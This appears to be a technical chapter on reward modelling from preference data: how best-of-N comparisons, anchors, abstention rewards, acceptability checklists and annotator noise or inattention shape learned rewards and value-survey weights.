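The true rewards affect these numbers only through the ranking. Suppose that for one prompt, the response at the 90th percentile avoids a dangerous medical error that the response at the 75th percentile makes, while for another prompt the two differ only in spelling. With *N* = 4, the gap is 3.3 in both cases. Whitfill and Slocum identified the same problem in ordinary comparisons, but here it doesn't depend on how reliably people choose, since the judge is always right.

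The gap also changes when the pool does, even if neither response gets better or worse. Suppose the developer triples the size of the pool by adding responses that all lie between the two. The weaker one drops to the 25th percentile, the stronger one rises to about the 97th, and the gap grows from 3.3 to 13.4.

The developer's choice of rejected responses also affects the spacing. Pukdee and colleagues analyse a version in which the rejected response is a single random draw from the pool. The same approximation then gives (*N* − 1) × log *F* plus a constant. With *N* = 4, the gap between the 75th and 90th percentiles is 0.5 and the gap between the 10th and 25th is 2.7, whereas both gaps are 3.3 with best and worst responses.

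### Why the usual data have no such target

In practice, the best and worst responses come from the same batch, so the chosen response is always truly better than the rejected one. Widening the gap between their rewards therefore always lowers the loss, just as it did for a person who never picks safety over honesty. Pukdee and colleagues prove that no finite rewards are optimal unless something limits them, and the learned rewards then depend on that limit. In a real project, the limit might come from the network's design or from stopping training early.

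Separate batches avoid this because the best of one batch is sometimes worse than the worst of the other. These apparent contradictions keep the gaps finite, but they are rare. With a large pool, one occurs on average in every 70 comparisons when *N* = 4, and in every 12,870 when *N* = 8. A data set of 10,000 comparisons with *N* = 8 would usually contain one or none, so even here the size of the gaps would depend heavily on training details.

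As *N* grows, the usual data become more like the independent version. Pukdee and colleagues measure the average squared difference between the gaps a reward model learns from the two versions, assuming a limit on the size of the rewards. This difference is at most a constant divided by *N* − 1 when the rejected response is random, and at most a constant times ρᴺ, for some ρ below 1, when it is the worst.

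The second bound is weaker than it looks because the proof takes ρ from the chance of generating the single best or the single worst response in the pool. If each has a chance of 1 in 1,000, ρ is 0.999, and with *N* = 16 the bound has shrunk by less than 2%. The log-odds formula needs responses that are individually rare, which is when this guarantee is weak. The formula is a good guide to what influences the spacing, but it won't predict the rewards from a particular training run.

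### Wider gaps but fewer kinds of comparison

A larger *N* makes it both easier and harder for a reward model to learn the right order. It helps by widening what Pukdee and colleagues call the margin, the gap between two learned rewards. The margin grows roughly in proportion to *N*, and when it is wide, a small error in the rewards won't reverse the order.

But a larger *N* also makes the comparisons more alike. The chosen response is nearly always close to the top of the pool and the rejected one close to the bottom, so the data contain few comparisons between middling responses. Connectivity measures this loss of coverage. For any two reward functions that the network could learn, we can divide how much they disagree about the training pairs by how much they disagree about the pairs that matter in use. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio across all pairs of reward functions.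 If it is near zero, two reward functions can fit the training data almost equally well and still rank important responses differently.

The accuracy guarantee subtracts a penalty for limited data that is proportional to 1 / (*N*² × connectivity), so a larger *N* helps only while connectivity falls more slowly than *N*² rises. The proofs don't establish whether or how fast connectivity falls as *N* grows, because the lower bounds on it shrink exponentially but the upper bounds contain terms that don't shrink. Connectivity did fall in the experiments.

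Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large *N* when labels are scarce and a small *N* when they are plentiful. They count each chosen-rejected pair as one label, although picking from a larger batch takes more work. A knockout tournament needs *N* − 1 comparisons to find the best of *N* responses, or 15 for a batch of 16. They put the number at about log₂ *N*, or 4 for that batch, but that is the number of rounds. If people have to read and compare long replies, the extra work could cancel much of the advantage of a large *N*.

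They also recommend shaping the pool of responses. The margin between two responses grows with the share of the pool that lies between them, so a developer can widen a margin by generating more responses in that range. For safety, they suggest generating many responses that are mediocre but not dangerous, to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones. This makes a reward model better at ordering the pairs that matter, but the sizes of the margins then reflect the developer's priorities in collecting data.

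### What the experiments found

The first experiment used 16 artificial items with known rewards and averaged results over 20 runs. With few comparisons, a larger *N* gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 comparisons upwards, *N* = 2 was at least as accurate as larger values, and with 131,072 comparisons it was about 10 percentage points more accurate than *N* = 8.

For a more realistic test, Pukdee and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback, a general data set of requests to chatbots, generated responses with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to judge them. A data set of 2,048 comparisons with *N* = 16 gave the same accuracy as one of 8,192 comparisons with *N* = 2. The smaller data set needs a quarter as many labels but twice as many generated responses (32,768 instead of 16,384). This time a small *N* never overtook a large one. When data were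 scarce, pairing the best response with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random one. When data were plentiful, the two methods worked about equally well. Tests with three other language models showed the same broad pattern, with more variation between runs on small data sets.

They then changed the pool by generating more or fewer responses in a chosen quality range, with *N* = 4 and 512 comparisons per data set.

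| Data set | Changes that raised accuracy | Changes that lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (harmful and harmless replies) | More low-scoring responses | More high-scoring or fewer low-scoring responses |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Fewer medium-scoring responses | More high-scoring responses |
| UltraFeedback (general requests) | Fewer medium-to-high-scoring responses | More medium-to-high-scoring responses |

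The safety result matches the theory most clearly. For mathematics, Pukdee and colleagues had recommended many nearly correct solutions, and they explain the result afterwards by noting that the original responses were already strong. The judge was also unreliable on mathematics, often scoring wrong solutions above correct ones, so to get a usable test they kept only pairs in which the correct solution scored at least 2 points higher than the wrong one.

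None of these experiments used human judges, and all of them measured whether the reward model put two responses in the right order. They provide no evidence that a score gap of 6 means a bigger improvement than a score gap of 3.

### A constant that training ignores

The constant *c* in the formula for the learned reward can differ from prompt to prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every reply to one prompt leaves all three losses unchanged, because they depend only on differences between the rewards of replies to the same prompt.

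For the most common kind of training, this does no harm. In KL-regularised training, the system maximises its average reward minus a penalty, α times the KL divergence, which measures how far its responses have moved from those of the starting model. The best possible policy, meaning the best set of probabilities for the responses, is

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / α) / *Z*,

where π₀ is the starting model and *Z* makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives two replies equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and α is 1. Training should then raise the better reply to 73%. If the rewards are 11 and 10, both replies' terms and *Z* grow by the same factor, exp(10), and the result is still 73%.

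Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on this cancellation. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) writes the DPO reward as β log(π / π₀) + β log *Z*, where β corresponds to α. The β log *Z* term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the loss subtracts one reward from another.

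Multiplying the rewards does change the outcome. In the log-odds formula, raising *N* from 4 to 16 makes every gap between rewards five times as large, which has the same effect on the best policy as cutting α to a fifth. A developer who changes *N* may therefore have to adjust the penalty too.

A developer also has to add the constant once to the whole response. A bonus of 0.1 for each step of reasoning would add 2 points to a response with 20 steps and 0.5 to one with five, which favours long responses. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) derives which changes to step-by-step rewards are harmless. A developer can add any number that depends on the text so far, as long as they subtract the discounted value that number is expected to have at the next step. Other additions can change which continuation is best.

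### Where the zero point matters

Comparing rewards across prompts causes problems. Suppose a developer keeps every response with a reward above 2 for further training. If the arbitrary constant is 3 for one prompt and -3 for another, they will keep poor responses to the first and discard good responses to the second. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt, and recommends testing a reward model on held-out comparisons, calibration and the behaviour it leads to instead of treating its score as an absolute utility.

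A zero point is also needed to reject every candidate. An assistant that generates four replies and sends the one with the highest reward will send one even if all four contain dangerous advice.

Abstaining is a similar decision. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. A system that is right with probability *p* gains by answering when *p* − λ(1 − *p*) is above zero, so

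*p* > λ / (1 + λ).

If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer gets -1 and "I don't know" gets 0, answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" when accuracy is above 50%. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 instead of 1, accuracy must be above 75%. Adding 1 to the rewards for correct and wrong answers, but not to "I don't know", would change the rewards in the first case from 1 and -1 to 2 and 0, so guessing would never do worse than saying "I don't know".

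*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tests this scheme by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the GSM8K problems. With "I don't know" fixed at zero, the model should answer only when the expected reward for answering is positive, but training only partly produced this behaviour. Below a critical penalty, the model kept answering, including on most problems where its earlier success rate was too low for a positive expected reward. At 1.25 times that penalty, it abstained on 11% of the held-out problems that it had previously solved in at most five of eight attempts, and on 1% of the rest. At four times the critical penalty, it abstained even on problems it had always solved. When it did answer, its accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in another, short of the 90% needed for a positive expected reward.

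Other researchers change the reward for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) points out that an earlier method, TruthRL, gives 1 for a correct answer, -1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which sets the break-even point at 50% accuracy for every question. TIAR instead sets the reward for abstaining to the expected loss avoided minus the expected gain missed, which is 1 − 2*p* with these rewards, where *p* is the model's recent accuracy on the question. Abstaining still beats answering only below 50% accuracy, but the difference in expected reward is twice as large, so training favours the better choice more strongly.

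*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model abandon an answer partway through for a fixed positive reward, which the developer raises or lowers to control how often this happens. The starting model never abandons an answer, which would make the KL penalty for doing so undefined, so the method leaves that action out of the penalty. The reward for abandoning can be positive because zero has no special status. For example, rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining lead to the same decisions as 1, -1 and 0.

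### Reward models with an anchor

Open-ended prompts usually have no correct answer to use as the anchor. One alternative is a reference response to each prompt, such as a reply written by an expert. Subtracting its reward from the rewards of the other replies cancels the prompt's constant, so zero means "as good as the reference". But if the experts wrote excellent replies to easy requests and mediocre ones to hard requests, zero will mark a higher standard on the easy requests.

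Wang and colleagues replace the reference with an artificial response whose reward the model learns during training. Their loss requires the chosen response to beat this anchor and the anchor to beat the rejected response:

L = -log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_anchor) − log σ(*r*_anchor − *r*_rejected)

This treats every comparison as if the judge had answered "some" to the indirect anchoring question, with the better response above the threshold and the worse one below it. Nobody asked the judge that question, and when both responses are excellent, the loss still pushes one of them below the anchor. The method's main benefit is that it can learn from unpaired responses, because each needs only a label of preferred or not preferred. Wang and colleagues report competitive results on three tests of how well language models follow instructions. Those tests compare the quality of responses, so they don't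 show whether the anchor separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) asks for that information directly by letting the judge reject all the candidates. Rejection counts as an extra option with a reward of zero, so with the logit formula the chance of choosing reply *i* is

P(*i*) = exp(*r*ᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(*r*ⱼ)).

The 1 comes from exp(0), as it did for the threshold in anchored best-worst surveys. A positive reward now means the judge would be more likely to accept the reply than reject it if it were the only candidate. An assistant could generate a few replies at a time and stop as soon as one scores above zero. The standard for acceptance depends on the prompt, so a reply that passes for a hard question may be worse than one that fails for an easy question.

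Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use two thresholds because they want to measure disagreement as well as quality. Their model gives each response an average reward *r* and a standard deviation *s*, which is large when people disagree about the response. Comparisons alone leave both the zero point and the unit undetermined, since multiplying every *r* and *s* by the same number changes nothing. Labels showing whether a response passes a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂ fix both:

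P(passes τₖ) = Φ((*r* − τₖ) / *s*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "excellent", and that a response passes the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3. These probabilities correspond to 1.28 and -0.52 standard deviations. The thresholds are therefore 1.81 standard deviations apart, which gives *s* = 0.55 and *r* = 0.71. The distance from acceptable to excellent becomes the unit, something that a single anchor can't provide.

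Fang and colleagues report that this improves reward modelling and the behaviour of the trained systems on four data sets in which people's preferences diverge. However, they generated the labels automatically from the scores of another reward model or an AI judge, and set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of those scores. "Acceptable" therefore meant "better than a certain share of the responses in the training data", so the label again depended on which responses were in the pool. The labels would have to come from people to represent what people find acceptable.

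### Adding an acceptability checklist

A best-worst survey of replies can include such labels at little cost. After picking the best and the worst of four replies, Ana ticks every reply that is "good enough to send to the user". Let *a*ᵢ be 1 if she ticks reply *i* and 0 if she doesn't. The combined loss is

L = L(full) − λ Σᵢ [*a*ᵢ log σ(*r*ᵢ) + (1 − *a*ᵢ) log(1 − σ(*r*ᵢ))].

The new part pushes the scores of ticked replies above zero and those of unticked ones below it. Here λ sets how much the ticks count relative to the picks, as it does in Fang and colleagues' combined loss, and is no longer the penalty for wrong answers. Jeon and colleagues treat praise as choosing what a robot did over what the person expected it to do. We can interpret Ana's tick in the same way, as choosing the reply over the least she would accept.

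Suppose the network gives the four replies rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, but Ana ticks none of them.

| Rewards | Best-worst loss | Checklist loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.99 | 7.46 |
| -0.5, -1.5, -2.5, -3 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Subtracting 3.5 from every reward does not change the best-worst loss but removes most of the checklist loss. The ticks therefore set the absolute level of the rewards, which the best-worst judgements cannot determine, as the anchoring question did for Ana's and Ben's values.

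The two parts of the loss have to use the same unit. If the developer trains only on the best reply against the worst, that part pushes the reward gaps towards twice the size they would have under the full likelihood, while the checklist part pushes them towards a size that matches how consistently Ana ticks. The final rewards would then be a compromise that depends on λ. Even with the full likelihood, Ana may be more consistent in her picks than in her ticks, so it makes sense to test several values of λ on held-out answers.

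People don't have to fill in the checklist for every prompt, because the network can apply what it learns about acceptable replies to similar requests. But comparisons can't show whether the zero is misplaced on the other prompts. The developer should collect ticks on a separate sample that includes every important kind of prompt, and check what share of the replies just above zero people accept. With this loss, the share should be only slightly over half. If an assistant should send only replies that nearly everyone accepts, it needs a higher cut-off, such as a reward of 3, which corresponds to a 95% chance of a tick.

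## Finding and handling inconsistent answers

People who answer sincerely can still contradict themselves, because two values may matter almost equally to them. People who click at random to finish the survey also give inconsistent answers, but theirs contain no information about what they value. A designer therefore has to work out what caused an inconsistency before deciding how to handle it.

| Problem | How it shows | What it does to the weights |
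|---|---|---|
| Random clicking | The model predicts the person's picks no better than chance | Pulls the sample's weights towards equality, by different amounts for different values |
| Ordinary noise | The person changes their mind mostly between values of similar importance | Shrinks all gaps by the same factor |
| Contradictions between sets | Preferences form a loop, or reverse depending on what else is in the set | Leaves no single set of weights that fits |
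| Contradictions about the threshold | A value passes after one set and fails after another | Pulls that value's score towards zero |
| Different rules for best and worst | The two kinds of pick give different gaps, even after rescaling | Makes the weights depend on which picks the designer uses |

### Two ways to lose the same information

In the logit model, an estimated utility is the true strength of the preference multiplied by the scale factor

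λ = π / (σ√6),

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in a person's judgements. The scale factor is 1 when σ is 1.28. If Ana answers with twice the noise, σ rises to 2.57, λ falls to 0.5, and her utilities fall from 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 to 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Her values haven't changed.

Now suppose that 80% of the people in a sample share Ana's utilities and 20% click at random. Random clickers choose each value as best a quarter of the time, so honesty's share of the best picks is 0.8 × 63.1% + 0.2 × 25% = 55.5%.

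| Share of best picks | Honesty | Safety | Autonomy | Enjoyment | Honesty ÷ enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana as usual | 63% | 23% | 9% | 5% | 12.2 |
| Ana with twice the noise | 44% | 27% | 16% | 13% | 3.5 |
| 80% Anas, 20% random clickers | 55% | 24% | 12% | 9% | 6.1 |

The order of the values is the same in every row, but the gaps between them change in different ways. Doubling the noise halves every gap, so multiplying the utilities by 2 would restore them. No multiplier can undo the random clicking, because it shrinks some gaps proportionally more than others. In the mixed sample, the gaps between neighbouring values, calculated from the best picks, are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.26 instead of 1, 1 and 0.5. The bottom gap shrinks by almost half because people rarely pick autonomy or enjoyment as best, so random clicks make up a large part of the few picks these values get.

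Random answers also pull anchored scores towards the threshold. If the random clickers tick half the boxes on a direct anchoring checklist, the share of people who place honesty above the threshold falls from 95% to 86%, which lowers honesty's score from 3 to 1.8.

Noise in a person's answers can change a decision, depending on how the designer uses the scores. If Ana's anchored scores are the weights, action Y beats action X by 3.5 to 3, and still beats it by 1.75 to 1.5 with twice the noise. If exponential shares are the weights, X beats Y by 0.63 to 0.37 when Ana answers as usual, but Y beats X by 0.56 to 0.44 when she is noisier.

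Noise also changes how much influence a person has on an average. Suppose Cleo has the opposite priorities to Ana, with utilities of 0.5 for honesty, 1 for safety, 2 for autonomy and 3 for enjoyment. If both answer equally carefully, honesty and enjoyment both average 1.75. If Ana's answers are twice as noisy, honesty averages 1.0 and enjoyment 1.6. Cleo's values then count for more because she answers more consistently, which is not a good reason to favor them.

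### Why noise looks like weak preferences

Another person might have utilities of 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 because she answers carefully but cares half as much as Ana does. Her picks would have the same probabilities as the noisy Ana's. Statisticians call this problem scale-factor confounding. We can estimate only the product of the scale factor and the strength of preference from choices, so we can't work out either one without further information or an assumption.

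An anchoring question doesn't solve the problem. If the same noise affects Ana's judgements about the threshold, her anchored scores halve too. Orme cites research showing that response error accounts for much of the apparent difference between people's hierarchical Bayes scores. Some people who seem to have strong values may just answer more consistently than others.

Reward learning has the same ambiguity. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that scaling up a reward has the same effect on predicted choices as reducing the noise. They therefore usually leave the noise level out of the model, except when the loss has several parts, because larger rewards could also affect the other parts. The combined loss for picks and acceptability ticks is one such loss.

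Noise in the judgements also reduces how strongly training favours the better reply. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a penalty α of 1, KL-regularised training should raise the probability of the better of two equally likely replies from 50% to 73%. If people's judgements had been twice as noisy, the learned reward gap would be 0.5 and the probability would rise to only 62%.

### Contradictions between sets

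In the balanced design for seven values, honesty and safety appear together in two sets. Ana's true gap between them is 1, so she prefers honesty in 73% of direct comparisons. If her answers to both sets show which of the two she prefers, she will contradict herself 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). For honesty and enjoyment, which are 2.5 apart, she will do so 14% of the time. Contradictions between close values are therefore normal, and the model can't estimate distances without them. Deleting everyone with a contradiction would leave mainly people whose answers show little more than a ranking.

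A loop is more serious. If Ana reliably puts honesty above safety, safety above autonomy and autonomy above honesty, no set of utilities can describe her. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the exact condition for paired comparisons. A single score per item can reproduce the odds only if the log-odds of the preferences add up to zero around every loop. Ana's usual utilities meet this condition, since the log-odds are 1 for honesty over safety, 1 for safety over autonomy, and -2 for autonomy over honesty.

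Noise alone can produce small non-zero totals, so the test has to compare the observed totals with those expected from noise. Xing did this with votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between replies from two language models. After he dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 32 models remained. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulated data where each model had a single score. In 0.8% of simulations, the share reached 4.2%.

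The votes don't fit a single scale, but the misfit is small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The misfit also doesn't show that any individual voter was inconsistent, because different people voted on different prompts, and combining the votes of consistent people who disagree can produce loops. A designer who finds loops in a values survey should first check whether they persist within groups of similar people or within a single setting. If they disappear once the question specifies the setting, the original question was too vague.

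### Contradictions about the threshold

People very often contradict themselves when answering the indirect anchoring question. Schramm and Lichters found that 72% of participants whose answers had real consequences, and 67% of those whose answers didn't, described a game as worth buying in one answer and not worth buying in another at least once. The direct method asks about each item only once, so people can't contradict themselves in this way, and the lack of contradictions doesn't show that their answers are more accurate.

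The figures are less bad than they look, because each person judged 16 games and each game appeared in four sets, which gave people many chances to make a mistake. If contradictions about different games were independent, a rate of about 7% per game would leave only 28% to 33% of people without one. The contradictions are probably less evenly spread than that, because one mistaken "all" puts four games above the threshold at once.

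Contradictions are also a poor guide to whether the scores are useful. Slightly fewer people in the group with real consequences avoided contradictions, yet that group's scores predicted choices much better. The opposite problem occurred for about 4% of the games, which a person's answers never placed on either side of the threshold.

A contradiction moves the score towards zero. Suppose each answer counts as a separate yes or no. If Ana places honesty above the threshold three times and below it once, the best-fitting score is ln(3/1), or about 1.1. If she places it above twice and below twice, the score is 0, even if she cares strongly about honesty and misread the question twice. Orme warned in 2009 that unreliable answers about the threshold might cancel the benefit of anchoring, and called for more research. A survey can reduce this problem by showing people their conflicting answers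 and asking again. Rezaei's consistency ratio can similarly flag conflicting judgements during an interview. But some people will change an answer just to look consistent when asked again, so the designer should keep the original answers too.

### When best and worst picks follow different rules

Most best-worst models assume that people pick the worst option using the same utilities they use to pick the best, with the signs reversed. A choice experiment on support for people with chronic pain tested this assumption. Participants saw three support programmes at a time, which differed in weekly cost and in how far they adapted information, advice, goals and communication to the individual. The researchers randomly assigned 156 people to pick only the best programme and 155 to pick only the worst. Four months earlier, they had also recruited 517 people to pick both.

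The scale factor was about 20% larger for best picks than for worst picks, so the worst picks were noisier. The two sets of picks also seemed to reflect different preferences. The best picks implied that people would pay £16.10 a week for information relevant to them, and the worst picks implied £8.60. For advice that fitted their situation, the figures were £21.60 and £15.30. Noise alone can't explain these differences, because willingness to pay is one utility divided by another, so the scale factor cancels. The other two features showed no significant difference.

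Asking people for both their best and worst picks seemed to make their best picks less reliable. The scale factor for the best picks was about 14% lower than in the group that picked only the best, and the researchers estimated that far more people ignored the cost when asked for both. This comparison is weaker because the larger group was recruited separately and differed in age, gender and income. The model also can't distinguish people who ignored the cost from people who hardly cared about it.

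The experiment used whole programmes rather than single items, and the researchers note that worst picks may be easier in other areas, such as judging states of ill health. Still, the result is a reason to compare best and worst picks in a values survey. Someone may pick honesty as best because they admire it, and never pick safety as worst because they fear being without it.

Random clickers can create a false difference between best and worst picks, so the designer should look for them before drawing that conclusion. In the sample with 20% random clickers, best picks give a gap of 0.86 between honesty and safety and 0.26 between autonomy and enjoyment. Worst picks from the same people give 0.53 and 0.43 for the same two gaps. The two kinds of pick appear to follow different rules, although everyone who answered seriously used Ana's utilities for both.

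### Checking individual respondents

Survey software often reports a measure of fit called the root likelihood, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the person's actual picks. If Ana picks honesty three times and safety once from her usual four values, her fit for those picks is (0.631³ × 0.232)^(1/4) = 0.49. Perfect prediction of every pick gives 1, and random choice among four items gives 0.25.

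Orme used this measure in his survey about fast-food drive-throughs. The fit was 0.044 higher for people who judged the 12 strongest features than for those who judged the 12 weakest. The difference was 0.079 when the model included the anchoring answers. He concluded that people answer less carefully about things that don't interest them. That is plausible, but the weak features may also have been closer together in importance, which would lower the fit even if people answered carefully.

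The larger figure is harder to interpret because people who saw the strong features answered "all" more often, and Orme's coding turned each such answer into four two-way comparisons, where chance is 0.5. This alone could raise the fit expected from random answers by 0.03 to 0.04. The same problem would arise in a values survey that compared people who saw mostly popular values with people who saw mostly unpopular ones.

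Another check is to show the same set twice. The next table gives the expected results if the set contains Ana's four values and the model already has the correct utilities.

| Respondent | Chance of repeating the same best pick | Typical fit for best picks |
|---|---|---|
| Ana as usual | 46% | 0.37 |
| Ana with twice the noise | 31% | 0.28 |
| Random clicker | 25% | 0.25 |

When a set is repeated, even Ana, who answers carefully, changes her best pick more often than she keeps it, so one repeated set is nearly useless for deciding whether to exclude her. Several repeated sets work better, especially if each contains one value that the person clearly preferred in other sets. Repeated sets are more useful for estimating the noise in the whole sample than for judging one person.

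The chance level of 0.25 is also too low to serve as a cut-off, because the software fits the utilities to the same picks that it then predicts. Suppose a random clicker sees one set four times. The most likely result is that one item gets two picks, two items get one each and the last gets none. Utilities fitted to those picks give a fit of 0.35, although the person expressed no preference at all. Simulated respondents provide a fairer comparison:

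1. Generate several hundred respondents who answer the actual questionnaire at random.
2. Estimate their utilities in the same way as everyone else's, adding only a few at a time to the real data so that they don't change the sample average.
3. Find the level of fit that 95% of them fall below.
4. Flag real people below that level, and look at their response times and attention checks before removing anyone.

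A retest days or weeks later shows whether the scores are stable, although a difference may mean that people have changed their minds. Hierarchical Bayes makes the two sets of scores more similar by pulling both towards the same average. A stricter test compares Ana's second set of scores with her own first set and with other people's first sets. If her second set is no closer to her own first set than to other people's, the survey hasn't measured how her values differ from the rest of the sample's.

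### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to exclude people. Schramm and Lichters removed 41 people for reasons such as failed attention checks, which left 448, and later removed people with extreme response patterns to check that their results held. But a cut-off for inconsistency also removes some sincere people. Suppose a sample of 500 contains 100 random clickers, and the cut-off flags 95 of them along with 8% of everyone else. Then 32 of the people flagged, about a quarter, are sincere. These 32 are likely to include people who find several values almost equally important, so the remaining sample will appear to have clearer preferences than the population does. A designer should report the weights with and without the exclusions.

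A random-responder class keeps everybody in the data but gives doubtful answers less influence. For sets of four, which allow 12 best-worst pairs, the probability of a person's answers becomes

P(answers) = (1 − *q*) × P(answers given the utilities) + *q* × (1/12)ᵀ,

where *q* is the share of random clickers and *T* is the number of sets. The pair "honesty best, enjoyment worst" has a probability of 0.370 with Ana's utilities and 0.083 with random clicking, so it counts as evidence that a person is answering seriously. But Cleo will often pick the reverse, which has a probability of only 0.0025 with Ana's utilities. Each time she does, the model considers random clicking 33 times as likely as before, relative to serious answering. If the model has no class for people with her priorities, it will treat a consistent minority as careless.

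Separate scale factors can correct for differences in noise between groups, or between kinds of pick. For noisier worst picks, the formula becomes

P(*i* is worst) = exp(-θ*u*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(-θ*u*ⱼ),

with θ below 1. The difference in the chronic pain experiment corresponds to a θ of about 0.83. This works because both kinds of pick share the same utilities. Giving Ana and Cleo their own scale factors is much harder, since the data don't show whether a person with small gaps is noisy or lukewarm. The designer has to add an assumption, such as that everyone's values have the same spread, and that assumption removes any real difference in how strongly people feel.

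If the best and worst picks still imply different gaps after rescaling, the designer can estimate utilities separately from each and choose which to use. Both estimates are less precise because each uses only half the picks. Utilities from best picks seem more suitable when the assistant chooses among good replies, and those from worst picks when the main aim is to avoid bad ones. Another option is to ask only for best picks, which requires more sets. Discarding the worst picks after the survey doesn't help if making them has already made people less careful about the best ones.

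### How pooling can hide a minority

Hierarchical Bayes handles noisy people without any special instruction, by relying more on the rest of the sample. As a rough approximation, the estimate for one person is

estimate = *k* × own answers + (1 − *k*) × sample average,

where *k* is the variance between people divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error of the person's own answers.

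Suppose 90% of the sample share Ana's utilities and 10% share Cleo's. The gap between honesty and enjoyment is 2.5 for the majority and -2.5 for the minority, so it averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If a short questionnaire gives a standard error of 1.25, *k* is 0.59.

| | Gap from Cleo's own answers | Estimate after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Cleo answers carefully | -2.5 | -0.7 |
| Cleo answers with twice the noise | -1.25 | 0.1 |

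When Cleo answers carefully, the estimate still shows that she prefers enjoyment, but greatly understates how strongly. If her answers are twice as noisy, she appears to prefer honesty slightly. Someone who clicks at random gets plausible scores close to the majority's. The results may therefore overstate agreement, and the minority will seem smallest where people found the survey hardest.

As a check, a designer can estimate each person's preferences separately and look at the people whose preferences reverse in the pooled estimates. Latent classes help if the minority is large enough to form a group. Giving known groups, such as different countries, their own averages also helps. Showing each person more sets helps in every case, as long as people don't get tired.

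### Limited attention in reward learning

When people judge whole replies, some differences are much harder to notice than others. A reply may contain a subtle but dangerous error that few readers catch. Xing's model describes the log-odds of preferring one reply to another as

η + β × Δ,

where Δ is the difference in reward that a person would see after thinking carefully, β measures how much of that difference they notice, and η is a habit such as favouring the first or longer reply.

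Suppose there is no such habit. If Δ is 0.2 and β is 1, the two replies are nearly equal in quality, and people prefer the better one 55% of the time. They also do so 55% of the time if Δ is 4 and β is 0.05, where the difference in quality is large but almost everybody misses it. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives both pairs a gap of 0.2. This is scale-factor confounding again, but now the scale factor varies between comparisons made by the same person.

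That can reverse the order of the learned rewards even when a majority judges each pair correctly. In Xing's example, replies A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With one choice of numbers, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of these comparisons gives rewards of about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest because its advantage over C is obvious, while A's advantages over B and C are hard to see. Collecting more answers of the same kind would not correct the order.

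Even when the order comes out right, low attention means the developer needs more answers. The number needed to tell which reply is better grows with 1/(β²Δ²), so if people notice a tenth as much of the difference, the developer needs about a hundred times as many. Xing proves that no method can separate reward, attention and habit using the choices alone without added assumptions. He recommends treating an almost even split on a safety question as ambiguous, since people may have missed the problem.

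Response times can provide some of the missing information. Xing reanalysed 31,854 judgements by 25 people, who decided which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their sensitivity to the same difference varied by a factor of six. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The response time for a single choice gave a little information about the size of the difference, while the choice itself gave almost none.

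Judging angles is much simpler than judging honesty. People can also answer quickly either because the choice was easy or because they didn't read the replies. When judgements of a pair split almost evenly, a developer could collect new ones from people who have more time or who see the relevant facts highlighted. If the split then moves far from 50%, the first group missed something.

### Teaching people to answer the way the model assumes

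Some annotators are attentive and consistent but follow a different rule from the one in the model. Knox and colleagues studied people who compared short paths through a computer game. Most reward learning assumes that people prefer the path that collects more points. They may instead prefer the path with lower regret, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. Buying a lottery ticket that wins, for example, scores well on points but badly on regret, because it was a bad decision with a good outcome. In the game, regret predicted people's choices better than points did, and the rewards learned with it led to better behaviour.

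In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's answers instead of the model. They taught all participants the game's scoring system, so the true rewards were known. Then they tried to steer different groups towards judging by points or by regret, without changing what the participants wanted.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Did answers move significantly towards the intended rule? | Was the learned reward better? |
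|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's points or regret | 39–43 | Yes, for both rules | Yes, for both |
| Trained people to apply the rule | 10 | Yes, for both rules | Yes for regret, no for points |
| Trained people, then switched to a new game | 10 | Only for points | Yes, for both |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Only for points | Yes, for both |

Displaying the figures worked well, but it requires knowing the true reward, which would make reward learning unnecessary. Training is more practical, but it can make the learned reward worse. This happened with people trained to judge by points, even though they followed that rule more closely than the control group did. The researchers attribute this to the rule, since even perfect answers about points can fit several different rewards. Training in regret didn't carry over to a new game, possibly because calculating regret had tired people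 out.

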